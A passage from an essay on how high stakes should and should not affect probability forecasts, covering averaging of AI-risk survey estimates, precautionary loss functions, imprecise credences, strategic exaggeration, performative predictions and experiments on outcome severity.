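The choice of average can matter a lot. For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about the probability of each of six steps that would lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six randomly picked answers, one for each step. The risk came out below 3% in about half of the simulations and was at least 50% in about 5% of them. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. A commenter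 in the essay's forum discussion put the ordinary average of the same results at 9.65%.

Bates argues that "means are misleading" here, using an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Bates is right about the number of civilisations, but the probability that any exist is 50%, which is itself the mean of 100% and 0%. The mean doesn't hide the answer in this way for a yes-or-no event, because the question is how probable the event is.

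The commenter made the same point with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bet pays 80 dollars if you win and costs 20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so your expected gain is 5 dollars. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put your chance at about 9% and turn the bet down. The commenter accepted that a geometric mean may be a good way to pool forecasts from different people. Bates's spread came partly from disagreement between respondents, so the case for a geometric mean is better there than for one person's own uncertainty. But once someone has decided how much weight to give each possibility, they should bet according to the ordinary mean.

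Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they were talking about what "true belief" means, not about betting. The median does describe part of the forecaster's opinion, since it is the level that they think the risk is as likely to be above as below. But medians don't follow the rules of probability. Suppose a catastrophe has three possible causes. A forecaster is sure that exactly one of them could cause it, with a 9% chance of doing so, but has no idea which. For each cause, the three equally likely values are 9%, 0% and 0%, so the median is zero. The forecaster would then have to give each cause no chance of producing the catastrophe, but give the catastrophe itself a 9% chance. The means are 3% for each cause and add up to 9%.

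No score for a single event can reward people for reporting the median either. Someone who is certain that the probability is 3.4% and someone who gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% expect the same penalty from any given report, so no penalty can lead them to prefer different reports. Some machine-learning systems output a whole distribution over probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) find more generally that no meaningful loss function gives such a system an incentive to report that distribution faithfully.

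The spread still matters for deciding what to investigate. In the example with a threshold of 1%, the forecaster who is certain of 3.4% pays 1 for the precaution and would gain nothing from more research. If the other forecaster could find out which of the three values was right, they would need the precaution only in the 10% case, and their expected cost would fall from 1 to about 0.37. Bates's main practical recommendation is similarly to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

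### Raising a failure rate on purpose

Engineers sometimes do choose an estimate above the mean, and have a theory for doing so. Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, was concerned with estimates that determine whether anyone acts to reduce a risk. An estimate that is too low can mean that nobody does anything, and an estimate of zero means that nobody expects any risk at all. He therefore defined a *precautionary loss function* as one with two properties. An underestimate costs at least as much as an overestimate of the same size, and the loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. His simplest example, for an estimate a of an unknown rate θ, is

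$$\ell(\theta,a) = \frac{(a-\theta)^2}{a}$$

With this function, an estimate of half the true rate costs as much as an estimate of twice the true rate. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is

$$a^* = \sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

where the mean and variance describe the analyst's uncertainty about θ. Ordinary squared error would give the mean alone, so the adjustment grows with the uncertainty.

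Norstrøm applied this to a pump, using offshore reliability data. The analyst's distribution for the pump's failure rate had a mean of 51.7 failures per million hours and a variance of about 2,050. The precautionary estimate is the square root of 51.7² + 2,050, or 68.7 failures per million hours, which is 33% higher than the mean. The adjustment shrinks as the analyst gathers more evidence. If the analyst had observed ten more failures, the adjustment would have been only about 4%.

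This is a reasonable way to choose a single value for a rate that nobody knows, much like the engineer's cautious river level. It doesn't give the probability that the pump will fail. To find that, the analyst has to work out the chance of failure at each possible rate and average the results. Norstrøm's distribution was a gamma distribution, a standard model for unknown rates, with a shape parameter of 1.31. For at least one failure in the next 1,000 hours, the average is

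$$1 - \left(1 + \frac{0.0517}{1.31}\right)^{-1.31} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the analyst instead treats the precautionary rate of 68.7 as the true rate, the answer is 6.6%. Over a whole year, averaging gives 32% and the precautionary rate gives 45%. The averaged figures already fully reflect the possibility that the pump is much worse than it seems.

Raising a probability because a failure would be serious can lead an operator to count the same harm twice. Suppose a backup pump costs 1 and averts a loss of 17 if the main pump fails in the next 1,000 hours. If the probability of failure is 4.9%, the expected loss is 0.83 and the backup isn't worth buying. If it is 6.6%, the expected loss is 1.12 and the backup is worth buying. The loss of 17 already reflects how serious a failure would be, so an operator who also raises the probability for that reason will spend too much on safety by their own valuation.

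Norstrøm's function compares an estimate with the true rate, but a forecast can be scored only against what happened. Suppose a sponsor turned the function into a scoring rule by setting θ to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for reporting r would then be (1 − r)²/r if the event happened and r if it didn't. This rule would be improper, because the best report would be the square root of the forecaster's credence. A forecaster who believed 5% would do best to report 22%, close to the number our forecaster was tempted to give "to be safe".

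### When there are no weights

All these averages require weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency, and that no theory can supply one instead. This suggests that forecasters may not have any weights. A forecaster without weights has no "distribution" whose mean they could report, so the footnote doesn't apply to them.

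Philosophers and statisticians represent such an opinion with an *imprecise credence*, a set of probabilities with no weights attached. Our forecaster might say only that the evidence rules out anything below 1% or above 20%. Weighting everything in between equally is not a neutral way to get a single number, because the result depends on the scale. The mean is 10.5% if the equal weights are on the probabilities themselves and 6.3% if they are on the logarithms. The evidence is unlikely to favour one of these scales, since it doesn't favour any part of the range.

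A forecaster with a range of probabilities has no single expected penalty to minimise, so they need another way to choose a report. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares several decision rules under strictly proper scores. One rule allows any report that is best according to at least one probability in the range. Under a strictly proper score, the best report according to each probability is that probability itself, so a forecaster whose range is 1% to 20% may report any value in it.

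A more cautious forecaster could find each report's highest expected penalty across the probabilities in the set, then choose the report for which that penalty is lowest. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty for any report below 50% is highest when the true probability is 20%. It is then 0.1825 for a report of 5% and 0.16 for a report of 20%, which is the lowest for any report. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore correct for this forecaster.

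But the forecaster is being cautious about the score, not the catastrophe. Schervish and colleagues prove that this policy selects whichever number in the range is closest to the report that has the same penalty whether or not the event happens. Under the Brier rule that report is 50%, so a forecaster with a range of 60% to 90% would report 60%, the lowest number in it. The forecast also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Winkler-style rule with a baseline of 10%, a report of 10% scores zero either way, so a forecaster with a range of 1% to 20% would report 10%.

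Stakes can change the report if the forecaster includes the harm L in the worst case. They then judge each report by the largest value, over all the probabilities p in the set, of

$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0) + pL$$

With a single credence, the term pL was the same for every report and dropped out. Here p is whichever member of the set makes the total worst, and when L is large, that is the highest one. Under the Brier rule, the highest member is the worst for every report once L is greater than 1. A forecaster with a range of 60% to 90% would therefore switch from reporting 60% to reporting 90%. So the claim that stakes are irrelevant depends on the premise of a single credence. Raising L further has no effect, however, so the report never goes above the top of the range.

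It is debatable whether this caution is sensible, because the forecaster's report does nothing to reduce the harm. The forecaster could instead compare each report with the best report for the same p, and choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The harm then cancels, because it is the same for both reports. Under the Brier rule, the shortfall is the squared distance from r to p, so this method gives the midpoint, which is 10.5% for the range from 1% to 20%. Two forecasters with identical evidence could therefore report 20% and 10.5%, and both could reasonably claim to be cautious.

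### Paying for an honest range

If forecasters could report a whole range of probabilities, no scoring rule could be strictly proper. Suppose one forecaster has a single credence of 5% and another has a range of 1% to 20%. A strictly proper rule must give the first a better expected score for reporting "5%" than for any other report. For the second, it must make the expected score for "1% to 20%" at least as good as that for "5%" according to every probability in the range. The range includes 5%, and by that probability "5%" has the strictly better expected score, so no rule can meet both requirements.

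Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce holds two incompatible views. He holds that rational credences are those that come close to the truth, and that sets of probabilities represent belief better than single numbers do. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that a rule must give all reports the same score if the honest range is to have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in that range.

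Singh and colleagues think these results leave out the person who will use the forecast. That person needs a method for turning the range into a decision, such as averaging its ends or planning for the worst. They could tell the forecaster which method they will use and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting gains, as in Savage's business. The forecaster would then know how to compare reports. But if the method is a fixed average of the two ends, a forecaster with a range of 1% to 20% can report "10.5%" and expect the same payment.

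Singh and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker announce the odds of each method in advance but choose the method at random only after seeing the report. For example, the decision-maker could draw a number λ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and use the probability that lies a fraction λ of the way from the bottom of the reported range to the top. The forecaster receives the Brier penalty on that probability, and calculates the penalty they expect by applying the same λ to their own range. If their own range is 1% to 20% and they report it, the probability used always matches the one they would pick. If they report only 10.5%, the two match only when λ is one half, and the expected penalty is 0.003 higher on average. Reporting any other range also raises the average expected penalty, so the forecaster does best by reporting their range honestly.

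The scheme's weak point is that it requires forecasters to adopt the decision-maker's λ when they judge their own prospects. A forecaster who has settled on a single credence of 10.5%, whatever λ turns out to be, would do best to report that number. The scheme therefore gives the right incentive to forecasters who have no weights of their own and are willing to use the decision-maker's, but it can't compel an opinion from someone who prefers to resolve the uncertainty differently.

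### Choosing a number from the range

If a survey accepts only one number, a forecaster with an imprecise credence may let caution decide which number in their range to report. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% and who reports 20% isn't shading, because they have no single credence for the report to depart from. Caution doesn't justify reporting a number outside the range. Under every strictly proper rule, reporting 25% has a higher expected penalty than reporting 20%, whichever probability in the range is used to calculate it. Someone who calls 1% to 20% their range but thinks figures near 20% are very unlikely has at least some weights, and should use those instead of caution to choose a number.

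The forecaster should also publish the range and say how they chose the number. Otherwise a listener can't distinguish a cautious 20% from the 20% of someone with strong evidence for that figure. A listener who knows that forecasters are unsure might also add their own safety margin to a number that already contains one. Given the full range of 1% to 20%, a listener whose action threshold is below 1% knows that the precaution is worth taking, and one whose threshold is above 20% knows that it isn't. For thresholds in between, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the listener can decide how cautious to be based on their own costs and losses.

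## When the forecaster wants to influence what others do

Most people who forecast a catastrophe hope that someone will act on their forecast. Premise 3 then fails, because the probability they report affects something they care about besides the score.

Suppose an official can pay 1 for a precaution that would avert a loss of 10, so they act only if the forecast is above 10%. The forecaster believes the probability is 5% but puts the loss at 100, perhaps because the official ignores the harm to neighbouring countries. To the forecaster, the precaution has an expected net benefit of 0.05 × 100 − 1, or 4. The official won't take it if the forecaster honestly reports 5%, but will if the report is just above 10%. Exaggerating by that much adds only about 0.0025 to the forecaster's expected Brier penalty, so it is the better choice for them unless a full point of penalty matters to them more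 than a loss of 1,600.

Here the size of the harm does affect the best report. A high enough report averts the harm, so the term pL no longer drops out. But the forecaster gains by shading the report only because they and the official value the loss differently. If they agreed about the costs and losses, and the official used the number correctly, an honest report would already produce the decision the forecaster wants.

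A forecaster who knows the official's threshold will report a number just past it. One who doesn't know it has to guess. If they think every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of action equals their report r. If action is worth B to them, in units of penalty, they want to minimise (r − p)² − Br, where p is their credence. Their best report is then p + B/2, up to a maximum of 100%. With a credence of 5%, a B of only 0.3 makes 20% the best report.

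### Paying an expert who cares about the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) asks how a decision-maker can get an honest forecast from someone with a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Under an ordinary proper score, the forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever their credence is slightly below the mayor's threshold for renting the hall.

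Boutilier's solution is to charge the expert for whatever they gain from the decision. Let d(r) be the decision that follows a report of r, and let b(d, x) be the expert's gain from decision d when the outcome is x. The expert then pays a penalty of

$$C(r,x) = S(r,x) + b(d(r),x)$$

where S is a proper scoring rule. The expert also gains b(d(r), x) from the decision itself, so the two amounts cancel and leave only S. If the kickback is worth 1, the mayor deducts 1 from the forecaster's fee whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier calls this a *compensation rule* and proves that every rule that makes honesty the best policy for such an expert has this form.

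The forecaster may refuse these terms. If they expect the mayor to rent the hall anyway, they do better by staying silent and keeping the kickback. To ensure they take part, the mayor must leave them at least as well off as under their favourite decision, for example by paying them 1 whenever she chooses the park. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts who want the same decisions, who have little at stake compared with the decision-maker, or who can't refuse, such as employees.

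The decision-maker can remove the expert's incentive to misreport by promising to deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision. To do this, the decision-maker must know what each decision is worth to the expert in each outcome, and the expert must be able to check afterwards which decision was taken. The decision-maker needn't reveal their own threshold. Keeping it secret without making the deduction reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

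Approximate knowledge of the expert's interests still helps. If the mayor knows each of the expert's values to within a range of width δ and uses the midpoints, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the Brier rule, the report can then differ from the expert's credence by at most the square root of δ, which is ten percentage points when δ is 0.01. The mayor loses little from such errors if δ is small, because they change her decision only when the expert's credence is close to her threshold, where the two decisions are almost equally good.

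The scheme works better when the forecaster stands to gain a kickback than when they want to avert a catastrophe. To offset the incentive of a forecaster who values averting the catastrophe at 100, the official would have to charge them about that much if the catastrophe came and the precaution worked, and few forecasters' fees are large enough to cover that. The official also has no good way to measure how much the forecaster cares about strangers, and a forecaster who wants to keep their influence has an incentive to understate it.

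### Counting the harm twice

A forecaster who raises a probability because the event would be terrible often has an audience that already knows how bad it would be. The official's threshold is 10% because the loss would be 10. If the loss were 2, the threshold would be 50%. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 5% but privately multiplies the odds by ten to allow for the severity, as an outcome weight of 10 would, and reports 34%. The official then pays 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.5, because the forecaster and the official have both allowed for the same harm.

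The official will buy the precaution whenever this forecaster's credence is above about 1.1%, because multiplying the odds by ten turns 1.1% into a report of 10%. That threshold would be right for a loss of 91, so the forecaster has in effect replaced the official's valuation of 10 with one of 91 without the official knowing.

The error grows if several people adjust the number. If an adviser hears 34% and multiplies the odds by ten again, the official hears 84%. Safety margins can also compound in regulation, where each assumption behind a risk estimate may contain one. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how US agencies responsible for health risks choose "conservative" assumptions that give high estimates. They write that if one set of assumptions implied one case of cancer per 100,000 people and another implied one per 10,000, most agencies would use the second,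 even if it were much less likely to be accurate.

Shading can also misdirect money. Suppose the official can afford protection against only one of two equally harmful events. An honest forecaster reports a 10% probability for the first event. A cautious forecaster believes the second has a 5% probability but reports 34%. The official will protect against the second event, even though it is less likely.

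### How audiences adjust

Readers who know that forecasters exaggerate can correct for it. If they expect a tenfold outcome weight, they divide the odds by ten and read 34% as 5%. But they will do the same to an honest forecaster and read 5% as about 0.5%. An official with a threshold of 1% would ignore a warning that should have led to action. To make these readers believe 5%, even an honest forecaster has to say 34%.

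Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty and a receiver whose subsequent action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the official wants a level of protection that matches the probability, initially considers every probability equally likely, and knows that the forecaster would like ten percentage points more protection. If the official took reports at face value, a forecaster who believed 5% would say 15%. The forecaster can credibly convey at most whether the probability is below or above 30%, and the official responds with protection of 15% or 65%, the midpoints of those ranges. The cutoff is 30% because a forecaster who believes exactly that would like 40% protection, which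 is equally far from 15% and 65%.

The official therefore misses much of what the forecaster knows, including the difference between 5% and 25%. If the forecaster wanted only one percentage point more than the official, their messages could distinguish up to seven ranges. If they wanted 25 points more, no message would be informative. Crawford and Sobel show more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

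A proper score changes this by lowering the expected reward for misreporting. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) analyses a sender who wants their value to seem higher than it is and is penalised more for bigger lies. In equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver, who expects this, is not systematically fooled. The sender still has reason to exaggerate, because the receiver would take a truthful report for an exaggeration of a lower value. Because the scale has a maximum, senders with different high values end up sending the same messages. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose firm does business with the company being rated. The more the analyst's pay depends on accuracy, the less they exaggerate, which suggests that a sponsor can reduce misreporting by raising the reward per point of score.

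Real audiences include both trusting and sceptical readers. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that if the receiver may naively believe the message as stated, the sender inflates the language and the receiver's resulting action is biased. A forecaster with a mixed audience has no single number that both groups will interpret correctly, because trusting readers will take 34% literally and sceptical ones will take 5% to mean 0.5%.

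Exaggeration may also get worse with practice. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which two senders with private information about their own preferences competed to influence a receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and exaggerated more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Theories in which people reason a few steps ahead or learn from experience only partly explained this. The pattern resembles Savage's "escalator to perdition", though the senders weren't reporting probabilities and had no proper score to discourage exaggeration.

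### An audience that ignores small probabilities

The best case for shading a forecast involves a listener who makes a predictable mistake. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for an official and the precaution a loss of 1, so the official should act on any probability above 1%. The forecaster knows the official treats every probability below 10% as zero. If the forecaster honestly reports 5%, the official does nothing and faces an expected loss of 5. If the forecaster reports 11%, the official takes the precaution and loses only 1, while the forecaster's expected Brier penalty rises by just 0.0036. The official is better off by their own standards, and the harm isn't counted twice, because the official would have ignored it at 5%.

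One reply is that the forecaster could correct the mistake directly by explaining that the probability is 5%, that the expected loss is 5, and that a precaution costing 1 is worth buying at any probability above 1%. This gives the official a reason to act that will still hold if they check it, and it may also help with the next small risk. It won't work if the official stops listening after hearing "5%".

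A forecaster also can't easily know that an audience neglects small probabilities, since people sometimes overreact to them. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) reports an experiment by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students said they would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional description of cancer. Catastrophes are easy to describe emotionally. If the audience is already overreacting, a forecaster who raises the number will make the audience's decisions worse.

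A published forecast will also reach people who don't make the mistake. An official who correctly sets the threshold for acting at 10% would waste money by acting on an inflated forecast of 11%, and anyone who combines the figure with other estimates would carry the error into their own work. If readers discover that the forecaster inflates some numbers, they will discount all of them, including the honest ones.

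These replies seem decisive for published forecasts. They are weaker for private advice to one official whose habits the forecaster knows well and who won't listen to an explanation. Shading the forecast might do more good in that case, but it would still be deliberate deception, and scoring rules can't be used to decide whether the benefit excuses it. The forecaster would also still have no reason to believe a number other than 5%.

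### Forecasts that change the event

So far the forecast has changed what people do about the catastrophe but not how likely it is. Some forecasts do both. A warning of a bank run can cause one, and a warning of an epidemic can lead to measures that prevent it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) write in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Without that assumption, even a forecaster who cares only about the score may have a reason to misreport.

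Suppose the catastrophe has a 50% probability if the public doesn't prepare and a 10% probability if it does, and the chance that the public prepares equals the reported probability r. After a report of r, the probability of the catastrophe is

$$q = 0.5 - 0.4r$$

An honest forecaster should report a number that will still be right once people have heard it. Setting q equal to r gives the only such number, 0.5/1.4, or about 35.7%, which is called the *fixed point*.

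It doesn't have the best expected score. As before, the expected Brier penalty has one part for uncertainty and one for error, but the probability in it is now the q that the report brings about:

$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

Substituting 0.5 − 0.4r for q turns the whole expression into 0.5 − 1.4r + 1.8r², which is lowest at 1.4/3.6, or about 38.9%.

| Report r | Resulting probability q | Uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Error, (r − q)² | Expected penalty |
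|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 0.2356 | 0.0064 | 0.2420 |
| 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| 38.9% | 34.4% | 0.2258 | 0.0020 | 0.2278 |
| 45% | 32% | 0.2176 | 0.0169 | 0.2345 |

When q was fixed, the forecaster could reduce only the error, not the uncertainty. Now a higher report makes more people prepare, which moves the probability further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Near the fixed point, a small error barely worsens the expected score, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating a little.

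The harm from the catastrophe doesn't affect the best report, which would be the same for a welcome event. The direction of the misreport depends on how the world responds. Take a catastrophe with a self-consistent probability of 5%. If each extra percentage point of report lowers the true probability by a tenth of a point, the best report is about 9%. If it raises the true probability by a tenth of a point, the best report is 0%, because understating the risk makes an unlikely event less likely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that whenever the probability moves towards the forecast, forecasters understate probabilities below 50% and overstate those above it.

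*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. Under every strictly proper rule, another report can score better than the self-consistent one, even when there is exactly one self-consistent report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, a best-scoring report strictly between the extremes has zero probability of being self-consistent.

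They also give an upper limit on the error. Under the Brier rule for a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, that is 0.4 × 11.1, or 4.4 percentage points, which equals the gap in the table. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, and errors of more than 5–10% were common. These were toy models in which the forecast often had a strong influence, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors are in practice.

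For yes-or-no events, a proper rule can make the error as small as the sponsor likes if the sponsor knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But all such rules reward accuracy extremely unevenly across probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for the same accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on the forecast's influence.

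Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each would be correct if published. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, because they have the same expected score. A forecaster who cared about the bank would choose 10%, and that report would be honest. Stakes can properly decide the forecast here because the evidence alone doesn't determine a single number.

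### Removing the incentive to steer

Oesterheld and colleagues mainly propose to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effect of the report. The forecaster treats the current probability as fixed, reports it, sees how the probability changes and reports again. In the example where a report of r makes the probability 0.5 − 0.4r, an initial report of 5% is followed by reports of 48%, 31%, 38%, 35% and 36%, which approach the fixed point. A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much, because no trader then gains by trying to influence the outcome.

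Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat salary and penalising those who fail an audit. Their pay then depends on the report only through the audit, so honesty is best if misreports are more likely to fail than honest reports. If the sponsor also keeps a strictly proper score, larger audit penalties bring the report closer to the honest one, but generally never all the way. Chan acknowledges the scheme's weakness, which is that the auditors need some idea of what the honest report would have been.

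Another approach is to ask for a separate probability for each possible response. In the example, the forecaster would report a 50% chance of the event if the public doesn't prepare and a 10% chance if it does. Boeken and colleagues show that such *conditional forecasts* have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the report, as long as the report affects the event only through the response. They are also more useful than a single figure of 35.7%, because they show how much preparing would help.

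But conditional forecasts can create a new incentive to misreport. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, and Boeken and colleagues both use an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a project to succeed and will take whichever of two actions has the higher reported chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, so the false forecast is never scored. The second action's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

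One solution is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe a scheme that divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen action. If the decision-maker takes an action that had a 1% chance, the score for the forecast about it is multiplied by 100, so the expected score is the same as if that action were certain to be taken. However, the decision-maker must be willing to take a bad action occasionally, and few governments would leave a city unprotected one time in a hundred to give forecasters an incentive to be honest.

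Boeken and colleagues offer two alternatives. The decision-maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, as in Savage's shared business, and add a proper score too small to change which action the forecaster wants. This requires the decision-maker to specify how good each outcome is. Alternatively, the decision-maker can estimate the penalty for error, (r − q)², and charge the forecaster for that alone, so that the forecaster no longer gains by steering towards an easier question. This estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same action, so it can't be made for a one-off catastrophe.

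Hudson makes forecasters compete by using Kilgour and Gerchak's method of scoring them relative to one another. A forecaster who steers the decision towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict improves everyone's score equally, and so gains no advantage. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, so no single forecaster can prevent a good action from being chosen by giving it a poor forecast. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters give honest forecasts for it.

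Hudson also tested the idea by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions fell and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained on the competitive score kept improving in both respects. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a catastrophe that experts disagree about. The method still worked even though the networks sometimes disagreed, but the experiment was only a toy setting.

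## Whether high stakes may change the credence itself

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report their credence, but it doesn't determine how they should form it. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, but dread leads a forecaster to believe the chance is 20%. The forecaster then expects to score best by reporting 20%, and anyone who relies on the forecast uses a probability inflated by dread.

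Over hundreds of such forecasts, the events would happen less often than the forecaster predicted, and the average score would be worse. But nobody can detect the mistake from the score on a single catastrophe. So it matters whether stakes do change people's credences, and whether a rational person could let them.

### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

The psychologist Elke Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people estimating something uncertain tend to err in the direction that would harm them less. In experiments she ran with a colleague, Hilton, people translated a doctor's words into probabilities. Most people gave "a slight chance" of gastric disturbances a higher probability than "a slight chance" of skin cancer, because gastric disturbances are more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either one gave skin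 cancer the higher probability. Weber's explanation is that someone who underestimates the risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups that would save their life, while someone who overestimates it only has a few unnecessary ones.

She suggests that people start from the phrase's usual meaning and adjust it by imagining other values it might have. When the outcome is frightening, they imagine more values above the starting point than below it. If this is right, the stakes affect the estimate itself and not just what people say.

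Weber finds the same pattern in estimates of price. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner, people judged the "true" value of a used car from several estimates, acting for either the buyer or the seller. Buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates and sellers' agents to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with a Volvo that a mechanic values at 2,300 dollars and an uncle at 1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might settle on 2,150. With plausible values for this extra weight, a buyer would put the true value at 2,025 and a seller at 2,275, from the same evidence.

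### The poisoned orchard

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether an outcome's severity changes estimates of its probability when everyone can see the same evidence. Each participant saw three grids of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count. Each cell represented an apple tree, grey if its apples were good and yellow if they were bad. Yellow trees made up under 5% of one grid, 50% of another and over 90% of the third. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, others that they were only sour.

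Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), describes these experiments in full, along with two others in which severity had no clear effect. The differences in the table are approximate and were calculated from the test statistics in the thesis.

| Scenario | People analysed | Comparison | Difference in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
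| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour | 5 points |
| Orchard, exact repeat | 100 | Poisonous or sour | 3 points |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour | 3 points |
| Falling bomb | 61 | City or empty fields | Not reliable |
| Falling bomb, with a grid | 110 | City or empty fields | Not reliable |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Farmer can act or can't | 3 points |
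| Falling debris, air force can choose the site | 205 (with the next row) | Town or wasteland | 4 points |
| Falling debris, no other site available | | Town or wasteland | Not reliable |

In the bomb scenarios, a plane was about to drop a bomb that would land somewhere inside a circle on a map, and participants estimated the chance that it would miss the river. Because nobody could do anything about it, Harris suspected that severity affects estimates only when someone could still act on them. If no decision depends on an estimate, getting it wrong does no harm, and neither overestimating nor underestimating is the safer mistake.

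The next orchard experiment tested this idea. All the participants read about poisonous apples. In one version, the farmer had asked for the estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. In the other, he had no way left to keep his daughter out. Participants gave higher estimates when he could act, except for the grid in which nearly all the trees were poisonous. A last experiment, about debris falling from training aircraft, varied both severity and control. Greater severity raised estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative.

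The severity effect in the orchard looks real, since it appeared in three separate samples, but the rise of three to five percentage points is far smaller than the jump from 5% to 20% that tempts our forecaster. The evidence that the effect depends on control is weaker. The first bomb experiment had a margin of error of about five points either way, so it could easily have missed a three-point effect. In the debris experiment, the key test, of whether severity mattered more when someone could act, was not statistically significant. Harris relies instead on separate tests of the two conditions and on a test of the whole predicted pattern, which the results fitted.

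Severity also explains only part of the overestimation. People often overestimate small proportions of any kind. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, the average estimate was 13% even for sour apples. Harris makes the same point about some older findings, such as that radiographers overrated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour. Such tumours are rare as well as severe, and their rarity alone could explain the error. Estimates of rare catastrophes can therefore be too high even when fear has no effect on them.

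Harris's idea about control also helps explain Weber and Hilton's mixed results. Severity reliably raised estimates only in one set of four medical scenarios. One of the four was about deciding whether to have a flu shot with a chance of life-threatening side effects. The other three, about a wart, a sprained ankle and an upset stomach, gave people little or nothing to decide. In other scenarios, a doctor at an annual check-up told patients what they might develop, and severity had no consistent effect. This pattern fits Harris's idea, but Harris noticed it after the results were known, and the scenarios differed in many other ways.

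Weber and Harris disagree about good outcomes. Weber expects people to raise their probability estimates for these too, because believing in a success can help to bring it about. Harris thinks that underestimating a good outcome does no comparable harm, and in four further experiments he found that making an outcome more attractive had no effect on people's estimates.

### A changed belief or a changed answer

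A participant who says 18% instead of 13% might believe a poisonous apple is more likely, or might have chosen a safer answer without changing their mind. Only the first would be a change in credence. Harris admits it is hard to tell which happened, but thinks the stakes probably changed what people believed. One of his reasons is that the participants who contacted him afterwards with questions asked only how accurate they had been.

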